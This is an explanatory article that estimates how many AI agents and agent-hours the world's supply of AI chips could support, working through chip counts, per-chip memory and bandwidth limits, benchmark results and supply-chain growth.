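# Inference compute supply as an upper bound on economy-wide AI agent-hours

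## What the ceiling is and how it is calculated

AI agents run on specialized computer chips, and the limited supply of these chips caps how many agents can work at once and how many hours they can work in a year. The cap on simultaneous agents is the number of chips times the number of agents each can run, minus the capacity taken by other uses. The main difficulty is estimating these quantities. The idea has been around for some years. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, opens with a remark by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that the resources used to train a model could afterwards run millions of copies of it.

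An agent here means one continuously running session of an AI model that plans, calls tools and acts over many steps. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count agents the same way and give as examples sessions of the models behind coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. A programmer with three coding sessions open at once has three agents. A company's "support agent" that handles 500 conversations at once counts as 500 agents. An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour.

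### What an agent does while it runs

A coding agent fixing a bug reads the bug report and a few files, writes out some reasoning, and issues a command, such as one to run the program's tests. Ordinary software executes the command and returns the result. The agent reads the result along with what came before, then takes the next step. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis recorded sessions like this to test hardware. According to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, a sample of 500 sessions contained 18,997 requests to the model, or about 38 per session. Inputs across the whole collection ranged from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean near 27,000.

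A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, either a word or part of one. The research organization Epoch AI equated eight hours of human thinking, at 380 words a minute, with about 240,000 tokens. At that ratio of 1.3 tokens per word, the average input in those coding sessions was as long as 20,000 words of prose.

Inference is running a trained model to produce output, while training creates the model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes two stages of inference. The model first processes all the input tokens in parallel, then writes its output one token at a time. Both stages happen on AI chips (also called accelerators or GPUs), which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) defines as processors specialized for the massive parallel arithmetic that AI models need.

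One copy of a model can serve many sessions at once, because the chip can load the model's parameters from memory once and apply them to every session in the batch. But each session also needs its own memory, to store a record of what the model has already read (the KV cache), and its own arithmetic and data transfer for every token it produces. Each agent therefore takes up part of a chip's capacity, and when that capacity runs out, another agent must either queue or slow down the others. Large models run across many chips, so the number of agents per chip is an average, such as four per chip for a rack of 72 chips that runs 288 agents.

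Agents also spend time waiting for tools to finish. Artificial Analysis gives its simulated tools delays of up to five seconds, with a median of about one second, and a real agent that compiles a large program may wait far longer. An agent-hour includes this time, which operators have a practical reason to count. *Reducing Batch Makespan for LLM Agent Workloads through Inference-Environment Coordination* (2026) describes a scheduling scheme in which each task holds its slot from start to finish, including waits. A chip can generate tokens for other agents during these waits, so agents that wait a lot use less of the chip per hour, and more of them may fit on it.

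### Why anyone wants a cap

The expected number of accidents is the error rate multiplied by the number of chances for error. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) writes this as E[failures] = Q × p, where p is the probability that one query ends in a safety-relevant failure and Q is the number of queries. If one agent action in ten million causes serious damage, a billion actions cause 100 accidents on average, and a trillion cause 100,000. Researchers can estimate p, at least roughly, by testing models, but Q depends on how much the whole economy uses agents, which laboratory tests can't measure.

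Records of past accidents do not show how often agent actions fail either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogs 487 cases, and in its main group of 336 cases, 81 (24%) led to actual harm. That share depends on how many researchers' demonstrations and how many field reports enter the catalog, and the paper warns that such shares are "not estimates of failure incidence". The catalog also omits agent actions that went fine, which are presumably the overwhelming majority.

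The remaining estimates are forecasts of adoption. The market research firm IDC (2025) expects more than a billion actively deployed agents by 2029, carrying out 217 billion actions a day. *When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure* (Refai-Ahmed, Tatipamula and colleagues, 2025) forecasts between 2 and 5 trillion agents by 2036. One version of its model starts with 25 billion internet-connected devices, increases that number by 5% a year, and multiplies it by a number of agents per device that rises from 2 to 100. Other versions level off at a maximum that the researchers set at 5 trillion. The calculation doesn't include chip production, so it can't show whether the hardware for 5 trillion agents could exist.

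These forecasts also count agents, whereas the supply of compute limits the total time agents can run. IDC's figures imply 217 actions per agent per day, or one every six and a half minutes around the clock. A coding agent whose tools return results in about a second acts far more often than that while it is running. IDC's agents must therefore mostly be installed software that sits idle until someone needs it, and their number could grow very large without using much more compute.

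### The identity

The number of concurrent agents, meaning agents running at the same moment, is

**N = C × s × u × n**

and the number of agent-hours in a year is N × 8,760, since a year has 24 × 365 hours. The table gives the four factors with invented round numbers. The last column shows what the same chips could do if agents had them all, all the time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Available ceiling | Hardware ceiling |
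|---|---|---|---|
| C | AI chips in service | 10 million | 10 million |
| s | share of those chips that run agents | 20% | 100% |
| u | fraction of time in use | 50% | 100% |
| n | concurrent agents per chip | 4 | 4 |
| **N** | **concurrent agents** | **4 million** | **40 million** |
| N × 8,760 | agent-hours per year | about 35 billion | about 350 billion |

C covers only installed and powered chips, which are fewer than the chips sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database counts delivered chips and notes that these can take more time to come online. Because chips vary widely in computing power, analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak computing power. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI bases the conversion on 8-bit arithmetic operations. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these per second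 as an H100, so a million TPUv7s are 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

C and n must use the same unit. Multiplying a count of H100-equivalents by the number of agents that fit on a newer, larger chip would inflate the result severalfold. Even with matching units, the conversion is rough because agents need memory as well as arithmetic, so two stocks of chips with equal peak computing power may support different numbers of agents. A more careful method is to calculate C × s × u × n for each type of chip and add the results.

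The factor u is the fraction of all hours in which the chips serve agents at full load. It differs from the utilization figure in Epoch AI's estimate of how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run, which assumed that the company used about 44% of its computing power for inference, at a utilization of 5% to 30%. The 44% sets an upper limit on s, because inference also includes ordinary chat. The utilization figure is the share of a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic that it achieves while it is busy. If n comes from tests on real systems, it already reflects the shortfall from peak, and using the utilization figure as u would count that shortfall twice.

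Engineers can measure n directly. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real coding sessions on a system to measure how many agents the system can serve at once while meeting speed targets. An operator who accepts slower agents can usually fit more of them on the same chip, so any value of n depends on the speed required.

### Two ceilings, and neither is a forecast

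The hardware ceiling, 40 million agents in the example, is the number that could run if every AI chip ran only agents. The available ceiling, 4 million, is the number that could run after accounting for other uses and idle time. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) makes a similar distinction for electricity. Its capacity figures show how many tokens AI's power supply could produce if inference used all of it. Actual capacity is lower because training uses 30% to 40% of that power.

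The hardware ceiling changes less easily than the available ceiling. It rises when factories ship more chips or engineers find ways to fit more agents on each chip. The available ceiling also changes when companies reallocate the chips they already have. For example, a developer that halts a training run and gives the chips to agents raises s within days. The available ceiling is the better guide to next month's typical load, but the hardware ceiling is the better choice for a limit that agents cannot exceed. Both leave out models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, which do not use the chips in C.

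A forecast of actual use would need to account for demand as well as supply. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If that continues, actual use will approach the ceiling. Li and Bye, writing in October, were less sure and thought supply might grow fast enough to create a glut of agents. The ceiling is the same in both cases, but actual use would fall further below it in a glut.

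Concurrent agents and agent-hours are also easy to confuse. N is the average number of agents running at once over the year. In the example, the chips set aside for agents can run up to 8 million at once, but they are in use half the time, so N is 4 million. The resulting 35 billion agent-hours could come from 4 million agents running nonstop, 210 billion ten-minute sessions, or a billion deployed agents of the kind IDC counts, each running about six minutes a day.

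### From hours to workers

A week has 168 hours and a full-time working week about 40, so an agent running nonstop works as many hours as 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 full-time workers. Li and Bye use this conversion to equate the hours of 1.9 billion agents with the working hours of 8 billion people. The 4 million agents in the example would work as many hours as 16.8 million full-time workers.

The ceiling measures how long agents can run, not how much work they complete. An agent may finish an hour of human work in minutes, or spend all day on it and fail. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed in Epoch's study of inference capacity, generating that many tokens takes between 48 minutes and eight hours. On tasks the model could do, an agent-hour at that speed therefore equaled between about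 an eighth of an hour and 1.25 hours of human work.

How agents spend their hours also matters, even when the model is fixed. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents running a 27-billion-parameter model up to 12 hours on automatically scored tasks. On one machine-learning task with a maximum of 100 points, a single agent averaged 52.0 after 6 hours and only 52.7 after 12. Two agents who shared notes and worked 6 hours each, also 12 agent-hours in total, raised the average by 5.4 points. In a larger comparison, with every agent working 12 hours, the best result from ten teams of ten beat the best from 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. On a task in formal mathematics, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100, against 19.0 for the best separate agent. A given number of agent-hours therefore does not correspond to a fixed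 amount of work, though the size of the gain from teams may not carry over to office work, much of which lacks automatic scoring.

### Which model, which workload, which date

The value of n varies between agents, so the ceiling depends on which agents are run. Li and Bye get tens to hundreds of millions of agents if the chips run the most capable models, and billions if they run cheaper ones. The workload can matter just as much. Epoch AI estimated the output of one model, Kimi K2.6, on all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025. The estimate was 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million, a fortieth as much, with 128,000 tokens of input, which is closer to a long agent session.

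Any ceiling also goes out of date quickly, because C and n both grow. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that the capacity to serve agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. A ceiling based on assumptions that were correct a year earlier would therefore have been too low by a factor of 4.6.

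## How many agents one AI chip can serve

The number of agents per chip, n, depends on how fast the chip calculates, how fast it reads data from its memory and how much memory it has. The tightest of these three limits determines n.

### One step on the hardware

A coding agent might have already read 100,000 tokens when it receives 2,000 tokens of test results. The chip first processes the new tokens, a stage called prefill. It loads the model's parameters (the weights) from memory and applies them to all 2,000 tokens together. Each byte it loads is used in many calculations, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs.

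Writing the reply, or decoding, is limited instead by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can move from its memory to its processing units. Each token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to go through the weights again for every token, and it does little arithmetic per byte loaded. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes the same difference between the two stages. Its benchmark was built from recorded coding sessions by the authors' colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, in which the median reply was 444 tokens long.

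The KV cache holds intermediate results for each earlier token, and the model reads it for every new token it writes. The cache sits in HBM, the fast memory packaged with the chip. *TripleKV* (Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cache takes 96 KiB per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. An agent with 50,000 tokens of context therefore needs 4.6 GiB. The Nvidia H100 NVL used in the paper had roughly 32 GiB left for caches after loading the weights, enough for about six such agents.

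While the agent waits for a tool, its cache still takes up memory unless the operator moves or deletes it. Deleting it means recomputing nearly all of it for the next step. In the tasks that Jaiswal and colleagues studied, a context could reach 100,000 tokens, while each step added only 1,000 to 2,500.

### Why many agents share one copy of the model

Suppose a rack holds 72 GPUs with 288 GB of HBM each, the amount SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* gives for Nvidia's GB300. The rack runs a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters stored in 4 bits each, so the weights take up 0.5 TB. Each agent has 100,000 tokens of context at 50 KB per token, or 5 GB of cache. Assume also that each GPU can read 8 TB a second from memory, or 576 TB a second for the whole rack.

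If a rack served only one agent, its chips would have to read 505 GB for every token, including 500 GB of weights and 5 GB of the agent's cache. With batching, the chips read the weights once for the whole batch, so a second agent adds only its own 5 GB of cache. With 4,000 agents in the batch, each agent's share of the weights is about 0.1 GB per token.

The saving from batching has a limit, because agents can share each read of the weights but each agent's cache must be read separately. With 4,000 agents, the caches make up 98% of what the chips read. Even if reading the weights took no time, the rack could generate at most 576 TB ÷ 5 GB = 115,200 tokens a second in total, and at that limit adding another agent would only slow down the others.

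### The memory limit

All the caches have to fit in the memory that the weights leave free:

**agents ≤ (total HBM − model weights) ÷ (context length × cache bytes per token)**

The rack has 72 × 288 GB = 20.7 TB of HBM. Subtracting the weights leaves 20.2 TB, enough for about 4,000 agents at 5 GB each, or 56 per GPU.

The figure of 50 KB per token matters as much as the amount of memory, and it varies a lot between models. Quilici and colleagues' measurements suggest a somewhat lower value for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model with about 1.6 trillion parameters. A server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs had room for the caches of about 22 million tokens, and one with eight B300s, which have 96 GB more memory each, had room for 43 million. If the extra 768 GB held the extra 21 million tokens, each token took about 37 KB. That is well under half of what the Qwen model needs, although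 DeepSeek V4 Pro has over 50 times as many parameters. Cache size depends much more on the design of the model's attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, than on the parameter count.

The same B300 server ran 384 recorded sessions at once, with about 112,000 tokens of cache space for each session. That is 48 sessions per GPU, close to the 56 in the example. This result shows how many sessions a real server could hold in memory, but not how fast each one ran.

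Agents can sometimes share part of a cache. If a thousand sessions start with the same instructions and tool descriptions, the server can store that opening once. But the chips also need some memory for temporary data. Quilici and colleagues found that about 44% of their sessions started at least one subagent, a helper with its own context. If each subagent counts as an agent, a benchmark that counts sessions undercounts agents, but each subagent also needs its own cache while it runs.

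### The bandwidth limit

Agents that fit in memory may still run too slowly to be useful. For each new token, the chips read the weights and the caches of all the agents that are writing:

**seconds per token ≥ (model weights + writing agents × cache per agent) ÷ total bandwidth**

When the rack's memory is full, each pass reads all 20.7 TB. At 576 TB a second this takes 36 milliseconds, so each agent gets about 28 tokens a second. Adding racks doesn't make agents faster, because each GPU still needs 36 milliseconds to read its own 288 GB at 8 TB a second. The ratio of memory size to bandwidth caps the speed of any system that fills its memory with active agents. An operator who promises more than 28 tokens a second has to leave part of the memory unused.

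The next table gives the number of agents per GPU in the same rack at three context lengths and three speeds. The speeds are the targets Artificial Analysis set when it launched its benchmark.

| Speed for each agent | 25,000 tokens of context | 100,000 tokens | 400,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens a second | 225 | 56 | 14 |
| 60 tokens a second | 101 | 25 | 6 |
| 180 tokens a second | 30 | 7.5 | 1.9 |

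Memory limits n in the top row, and bandwidth limits it in the other two rows. The value of n differs by a factor of 120 between opposite corners of the table, with the same hardware and model.

Two techniques loosen the bandwidth limit. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so one read of the memory can yield more than one token. In sparse attention, which DeepSeek V4 Pro uses, the model reads only part of the cache for each token. Neither technique removes the memory capacity limit, because the cache still has to be stored.

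### The arithmetic limit

A model needs about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, for each parameter that it applies to a token. Many large models apply only a fraction of their parameters to any one token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion. If the hypothetical model uses 50 billion, each token costs about 100 billion operations. The limit is then

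**agents ≤ (operations per second × seconds per step) ÷ (operations per token × new tokens per step)**

At 28 tokens a second, a reply of 444 tokens takes about 16 seconds. Quilici and colleagues found a median gap of 3.84 seconds between one reply and the next request, mostly spent running tools, so a step takes about 20 seconds. If each step involves 2,500 new tokens, the top of Jaiswal and colleagues' range, and each GPU achieves 2 quadrillion operations a second in practice, the rack could handle the arithmetic of about 11,500 agents, nearly three times as many as its memory can hold.

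This margin is smaller than it looks, because the formula leaves out the work of comparing each new token with the earlier ones, which grows with the context. The margin also depends on keeping each agent's cache between steps. If the server deleted the cache after every step, it would have to reread 100,000 tokens each time, and the rack could serve at most about 290 agents, or four per GPU.

Subagents cause some of this rereading even on a well-run system. Each one starts with a fresh context, so the server has to process its whole first request. SemiAnalysis found that these requests arrive in bursts and mainly lengthen the wait for the first token. Operators often put reading and writing on separate chips so that neither slows the other, and the best GB200 and GB300 configurations in the AgentX results did so. But chips that only read input don't store the caches of running agents for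 long. If a third of the rack's 72 GPUs only read input, the other 48 would have room for about 2,700 agents, and the rack's average would fall from 56 agents per GPU to 37.

### What waiting for tools does

An agent waiting for a tool uses no arithmetic or bandwidth. If half the agents in the full rack are waiting at any moment, the chips read only half the caches for each token, and the agents that are writing get about 54 tokens a second instead of 28. But the rack still can't take a 4,001st agent at this context length, because the waiting agents' caches remain in memory. *CacheWise* (2026), a study of coding agents, likewise counts the caches of active, queued and inactive sessions when it compares their total size with the memory available.

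To fit more agents, the operator has to move the caches of waiting agents, usually to the server's ordinary memory (DRAM) or its solid-state drives. The memory limit then applies only to the agents that are not waiting. The gain depends on how much of their time agents spend waiting. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, ran the coding tool Claude Code on 144 programming tasks with two different models. Excluding task setup, tools took an average of 20% of the running time with one model and 35% with the other. If the rack could move every waiting agent's cache instantly, it would hold between 5,000 and 6,200 agents instead of 4,000. This gain is useful but small compared with the effects of context length and speed. It would be far larger for agents that spend most of the day waiting for long computations or for a person.

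Moving caches does take bandwidth. At 56 agents per GPU and 20 seconds per step, reloading every agent's 5 GB at every step would require moving 14 GB a second into each GPU. The SSDs in Jaiswal and colleagues' tests delivered 2 to 5 GB a second. DRAM is much faster. Quilici and colleagues report that a server in one test reloaded 32,000 tokens of cache from DRAM in about 0.32 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds to recompute them.

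Most of those transfers would also be pointless. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) examined four public collections of agent sessions and found that a few long calls, such as software installations, builds and test suites, account for most of the waiting. An operator who moves caches only during these calls would get most of the benefit with few transfers, but it is hard to know in advance which calls will be long. The paper proposes reading the progress reports that many tools already produce, such as a count of the tests finished so far.

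Jaiswal and colleagues measured what happens without such foresight by running up to 20 agents on the H100 that had room for about six. The caches grew to 127 GiB, nearly four times the memory available for them, and the server moved the least recently used ones to DRAM and SSD. The GPU worked on only four to nine requests at a time, and up to half of the agents, on average, were stalled while their caches loaded. All 20 agents were "running" in that their sessions were open, but they spent much of their time waiting for the chip rather than for tools.

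Researchers have tried several remedies:

- *Continuum* (2025) keeps a waiting agent's cache on the GPU for a limited time, since an agent that loses its place has to queue for it again even when its cache is safe in DRAM. The price is that other agents can't use the space.
- A system called TokenCake moves the cache to DRAM and brings it back to the GPU shortly before it expects the tool to finish. Jaiswal and colleagues found that the returning caches then compete with other agents for scarce GPU memory.
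- Their own system, TripleKV, predicts when the tool will finish and moves the cache only from SSD to DRAM ahead of time. In their tests, the share of requests that had to stop for an SSD read fell from between 45% and 76% to under 10%.

These methods can help a server run more smoothly when it has more agents than its memory can hold, but the waiting time limits how many more agents they let it serve at full speed.

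### What the AA-AgentPerf benchmark measured

The formulas assume hardware that works perfectly. AA-AgentPerf, Artificial Analysis' test using recorded coding sessions, provides a check on them. The sessions have up to 200 turns. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* page gives a median reply length of about 150 tokens, with one in twenty replies at about 2,000 or more.

In the version that Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026, the test software doubled the number of simulated agents until the system missed a target, then searched between the last success and the first failure for the exact maximum. The three targets for DeepSeek V4 Pro were 20 tokens a second with a wait of at most 10 seconds for the first token, 60 tokens a second with at most 5 seconds, and 180 tokens a second with at most 3 seconds. To meet a target, three quarters of the requests had to reach its speed, and 95% had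 to produce their first token in time.

Unlike older tests, the benchmark allows the methods that companies use in practice, including cache reuse, speculative decoding and separate chips for reading input and writing output. This makes the results more realistic, but they also depend on how well the software is tuned. Nvidia submitted the configurations for its B300 and GB300 systems. Artificial Analysis built its own configurations for the older Nvidia H200 and AMD's MI355X, and warned that these two might have more room for improvement.

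Artificial Analysis publishes its results as live charts, and the clearest written per-chip figures come from Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in them. Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per GPU for the GB300 rack and 1.4 for the H200, both at 30 tokens a second. At that rate, a 72-GPU GB300 rack would serve about 4,100 agents. The H200 serves so few partly because a model this large leaves little of its memory free for caches. Nvidia lists speed targets of 30, 100 and 300 tokens a second, which differ from the ones Artificial Analysis announced, so these figures don't show how many agents each chip could serve at the 20-token target.

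The benchmark's 57.5 is close to the worked example's 56 only by coincidence. The benchmark's inputs average 27,000 tokens, about a quarter of the context in the example. At that length and 30 tokens a second, the bandwidth formula would allow the hypothetical model about 190 agents per GPU. The real system, running a different model of comparable size, reached less than a third of that.

Several things probably contribute to the shortfall. Chips don't always reach their rated bandwidth, and they have to exchange data with one another. Reading new input takes up time or chips. The targets also apply to the slower requests, so the operator has to keep capacity in reserve for busy moments.

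At 100,000 tokens of context, the number of agents a GB300 can serve would drop from the measured 57.5 to about 16 if it fell in proportion to the increase in context length. The drop should be smaller for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because with sparse attention the chip doesn't have to read the whole cache. The AgentX test, which ran 48 sessions on each B300 with no speed target, roughly indicates the upper end. A few dozen agents per GPU seems reasonable for a current large model at moderate speed, and more than a hundred would require short contexts or a model with a much smaller cache.

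Nvidia reports 61,400 agents per megawatt on the GB300 and 2,600 on the H200. Dividing the GB300's 57.5 agents per GPU by 61,400 agents per megawatt gives about 940 watts per GPU. This covers only the GPU and its HBM, because Artificial Analysis leaves out CPUs, networking and cooling. A data center with a one-megawatt supply would therefore serve considerably fewer agents than Nvidia's figures.

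*NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) reports that, at the slower target of 20 tokens a second, the GB300 rack serves 91,507 agents per megawatt and an AMD system with eight MI355Xs serves 3,551. This is a secondhand account and deserves some caution. Still, 91,507 is 1.49 times Nvidia's figure for 30 tokens a second, close to the 1.5 ratio between the two speeds. The bandwidth formula predicts almost the same trade-off when caches make up most of the reading.

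Artificial Analysis no longer searches for a maximum number of agents. It now tests each system at fixed numbers of agents and plots total throughput against the speed of each request. The throughput includes input tokens that the server took from the cache, so dividing it by the speed per agent would greatly overstate the number of agents. Finding n from the newer results requires looking up how many agents were running at each point.

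### Processors and DRAM for the tools

An agent's commands run on ordinary processors (CPUs), usually inside a sandbox, which isolates them from other software. Each sandbox needs processor time and memory (DRAM). If either ran out before the AI chips did, fewer agents could run than the AI chips could serve.

Processor time looks like the smaller problem. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a coding agent used an average of 8% to 13% of one processor core, depending on the model. At that rate, the 57.5 agents on a GB300 would use between four and eight cores.

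Memory is a tighter limit than CPU cores. The same agents used about 185 MB each when no tool was running, but a test suite or an installation could raise this to 2 to 4 GB. If the operator reserved each agent's peak memory, a computer with 128 GB of DRAM could run only 32 to 64 agents, and its 24 cores would be less than 36% busy. Reserving memory this way would take 115 to 230 GB of DRAM per GB300.

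Most of that memory would sit unused, because the bursts last only a second or two. In the most extreme case, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) also examined more than 100 sandboxes on a commercial platform and found them idle most of the time, with sharp spikes during tool calls.

An operator with thousands of agents can reserve far less for each than its peak use, because most of them are unlikely to peak at the same time. If too many do, the operating system may shut down a sandbox, and the agent loses its work. Zheng and colleagues found the bursts hard to predict, even when they ran the same task again, so operators have to keep some capacity in reserve.

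Memory use also depends heavily on the kind of work. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) used a simpler sandbox that needed about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak. Running 512 of these at once took only 5% of the 2 TB of DRAM in a GPU server. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) measured peaks of 9 to 156 MB for the tools of coding agents, 13 GB for web search, and 99 GB for answering questions from a large local collection of documents. In the last two cases, one sandbox stayed in memory and served successive requests, so memory use need not grow with each additional agent.

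Caches moved off the chips use the same DRAM as the tools. Quilici and colleagues advise giving a server that moves caches this way 1.5 to 3 times as much DRAM as HBM cache space. For the rack in the example, that would be 30 to 60 TB, or roughly 420 to 840 GB per GPU, several times what the tools would need even at their peaks. The B300 server in the AgentX test had 3 TB for eight GPUs, or 375 GB each. That would comfortably cover the tools of 57.5 coding agents, but not a cache store of the recommended size as well.

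The industry is adding processors and memory in response. In *Agentic AI Pushes CPUs to Pack 400 GB of Memory*, Mujtaba relays a Korean report that data centers used to have eight GPUs per CPU, now have four, and may soon have one. Processor makers reportedly plan to raise the memory per CPU from 96–256 GB to 300–400 GB, though the report leaves the type of memory unclear. DRAM is scarce, and making more HBM for AI chips leaves less of it for the servers that run agents' tools. In an October 2026 column in the *Korea JoongAng Daily*, Lee cites the memory maker Micron, according to which HBM takes about three times as many silicon wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM.

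A DRAM shortage could keep the number of agents below what the chips could serve, especially if the agents run heavy test suites. But this limit is less fixed than the supply of AI chips, because tools don't have to run next to the model. A coding agent can run its commands on a general cloud server or the programmer's laptop, using computers that weren't bought for AI.

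## How many AI chips exist and how many will ship

Chip companies publish their revenue but rarely how many chips they sell, so analysts have to estimate C, the number of chips in service. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Probably only 12 to 16 million of these were running by then, because buyers need time to install them.

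Epoch AI also counts roughly 20 million individual chips shipped by late 2025. This matches the total in H100-equivalents only because weaker and stronger chips happen to balance out. Google's TPU v5e has about a fifth of an H100's computing power, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips have more than twice as much as an H100.

### How analysts estimate sales

Nvidia accounts for about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so an estimate of the total depends mostly on estimates of Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's reported revenue from computing products, which was $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Epoch subtracts a small amount for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by its estimated price.

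The prices are the weakest part of the estimate. Estimates for a rack of 72 GB200s, the model before the GB300, work out to $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, but that includes some networking equipment that Nvidia reports separately. Epoch settled on a range of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip.

One direct check on Epoch's model comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells, not counting China. Huang counted each Blackwell chip as two because it contains two pieces of silicon, so the comparable number is 3 million. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Because a Blackwell has more than twice the computing power of a Hopper, the model's undercount of Blackwells outweighs its overcount of Hoppers, but correcting both would raise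 the estimate of the world's total computing power by only about 5%.

Other designers require other methods:

- Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, estimate what Google pays Broadcom in total, then divide by a price per chip built up from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin.
- Amazon has disclosed how many of its Trainium2 chips it has deployed. Before that, You and colleagues had to reason from two large data centers that held about 1.3 million of them, and guessed that the total was between 2 and 3 million.
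- For Huawei, Epoch combines other analysts' counts, which disagree widely. For 2025 the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend chips, while SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. You and colleagues chose a figure near the high end, equal to about 530,000 H100s. That is only about 4% of the computing power sold that year, so even a large error here would hardly change the total.

Epoch AI gives most of its individual estimates a 90% interval that extends a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure. If the total were equally uncertain, it would lie between 13 and 30 million H100-equivalents. The uncertainty is probably smaller, because errors for different designers partly cancel and Huang's numbers constrain much of the Nvidia share.

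### How fast the total is growing

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that available AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). In October it reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

The January and October figures both describe growth in sales, although the January figure sounds like growth in all chips in existence. According to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Epoch fitted the 3.3-fold trend to quarterly sales. The two rates are consistent, and differ because they cover different periods, only one of which includes the surge of 2023. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth multiply sales by 37.5, which averages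 out to about 3.3-fold a year.

The stock tripled in 2025, while new installations grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI. Those two ratios and the total of 20 million are enough to estimate the figures for earlier years. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that sales grow 2.5-fold again.

| Year | Sold that year (million H100-equivalents) | Total sold by year-end (million) |
|---|---|---|
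| Up to 2023 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 |
| 2026, if sales grow 2.5-fold | 33 | 53 |

The stock could grow faster than sales in 2025 because so few chips existed before 2024. As the stock gets larger, its growth rate falls toward that of sales. In this projection, the stock grows 2.7-fold in 2026 and would grow about 2.6-fold in 2027.

Two other figures support the reconstruction. The quarterly entries in the January version of Epoch AI's database add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2022 and 2023, close to the 1.7 million in the table. About 16 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the third quarter of 2025. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth given in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, that total would reach about 42 million by the third quarter of 2026 and a little over 50 million by the end of that year.

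Growth rates that include 2023 may be slightly too high because the database covers AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. In the first quarter of that year, these three contributed about 230,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of all the computing power sold. Unless the analyst adjusts for it, their addition to the database appears as growth in any trend that starts before 2024. The 2.5-fold rate since 2024 doesn't have this problem.

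It is less clear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. A single quarter can also overstate growth. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips.

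### The three inputs of a chip

How long this growth will last depends partly on the supply of components, so past sales are not enough to predict it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the three most important components. Logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced ones. The memory, HBM, comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the logic die and stacks of HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon, whose short, dense wiring moves data between them quickly.

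A shortage of advanced logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging delays the finished AI chip. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production.

AI chips used 12% of logic die output, so AI companies could double their supply of dies by outbidding the makers of phones and personal computers for another 12%. Almost nobody else was buying HBM, so making more AI chips required producing more HBM.

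All three HBM suppliers had effectively sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. This is better evidence of scarcity than the 90% share, because HBM has few other uses, so AI companies would buy most of it even in a glut. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

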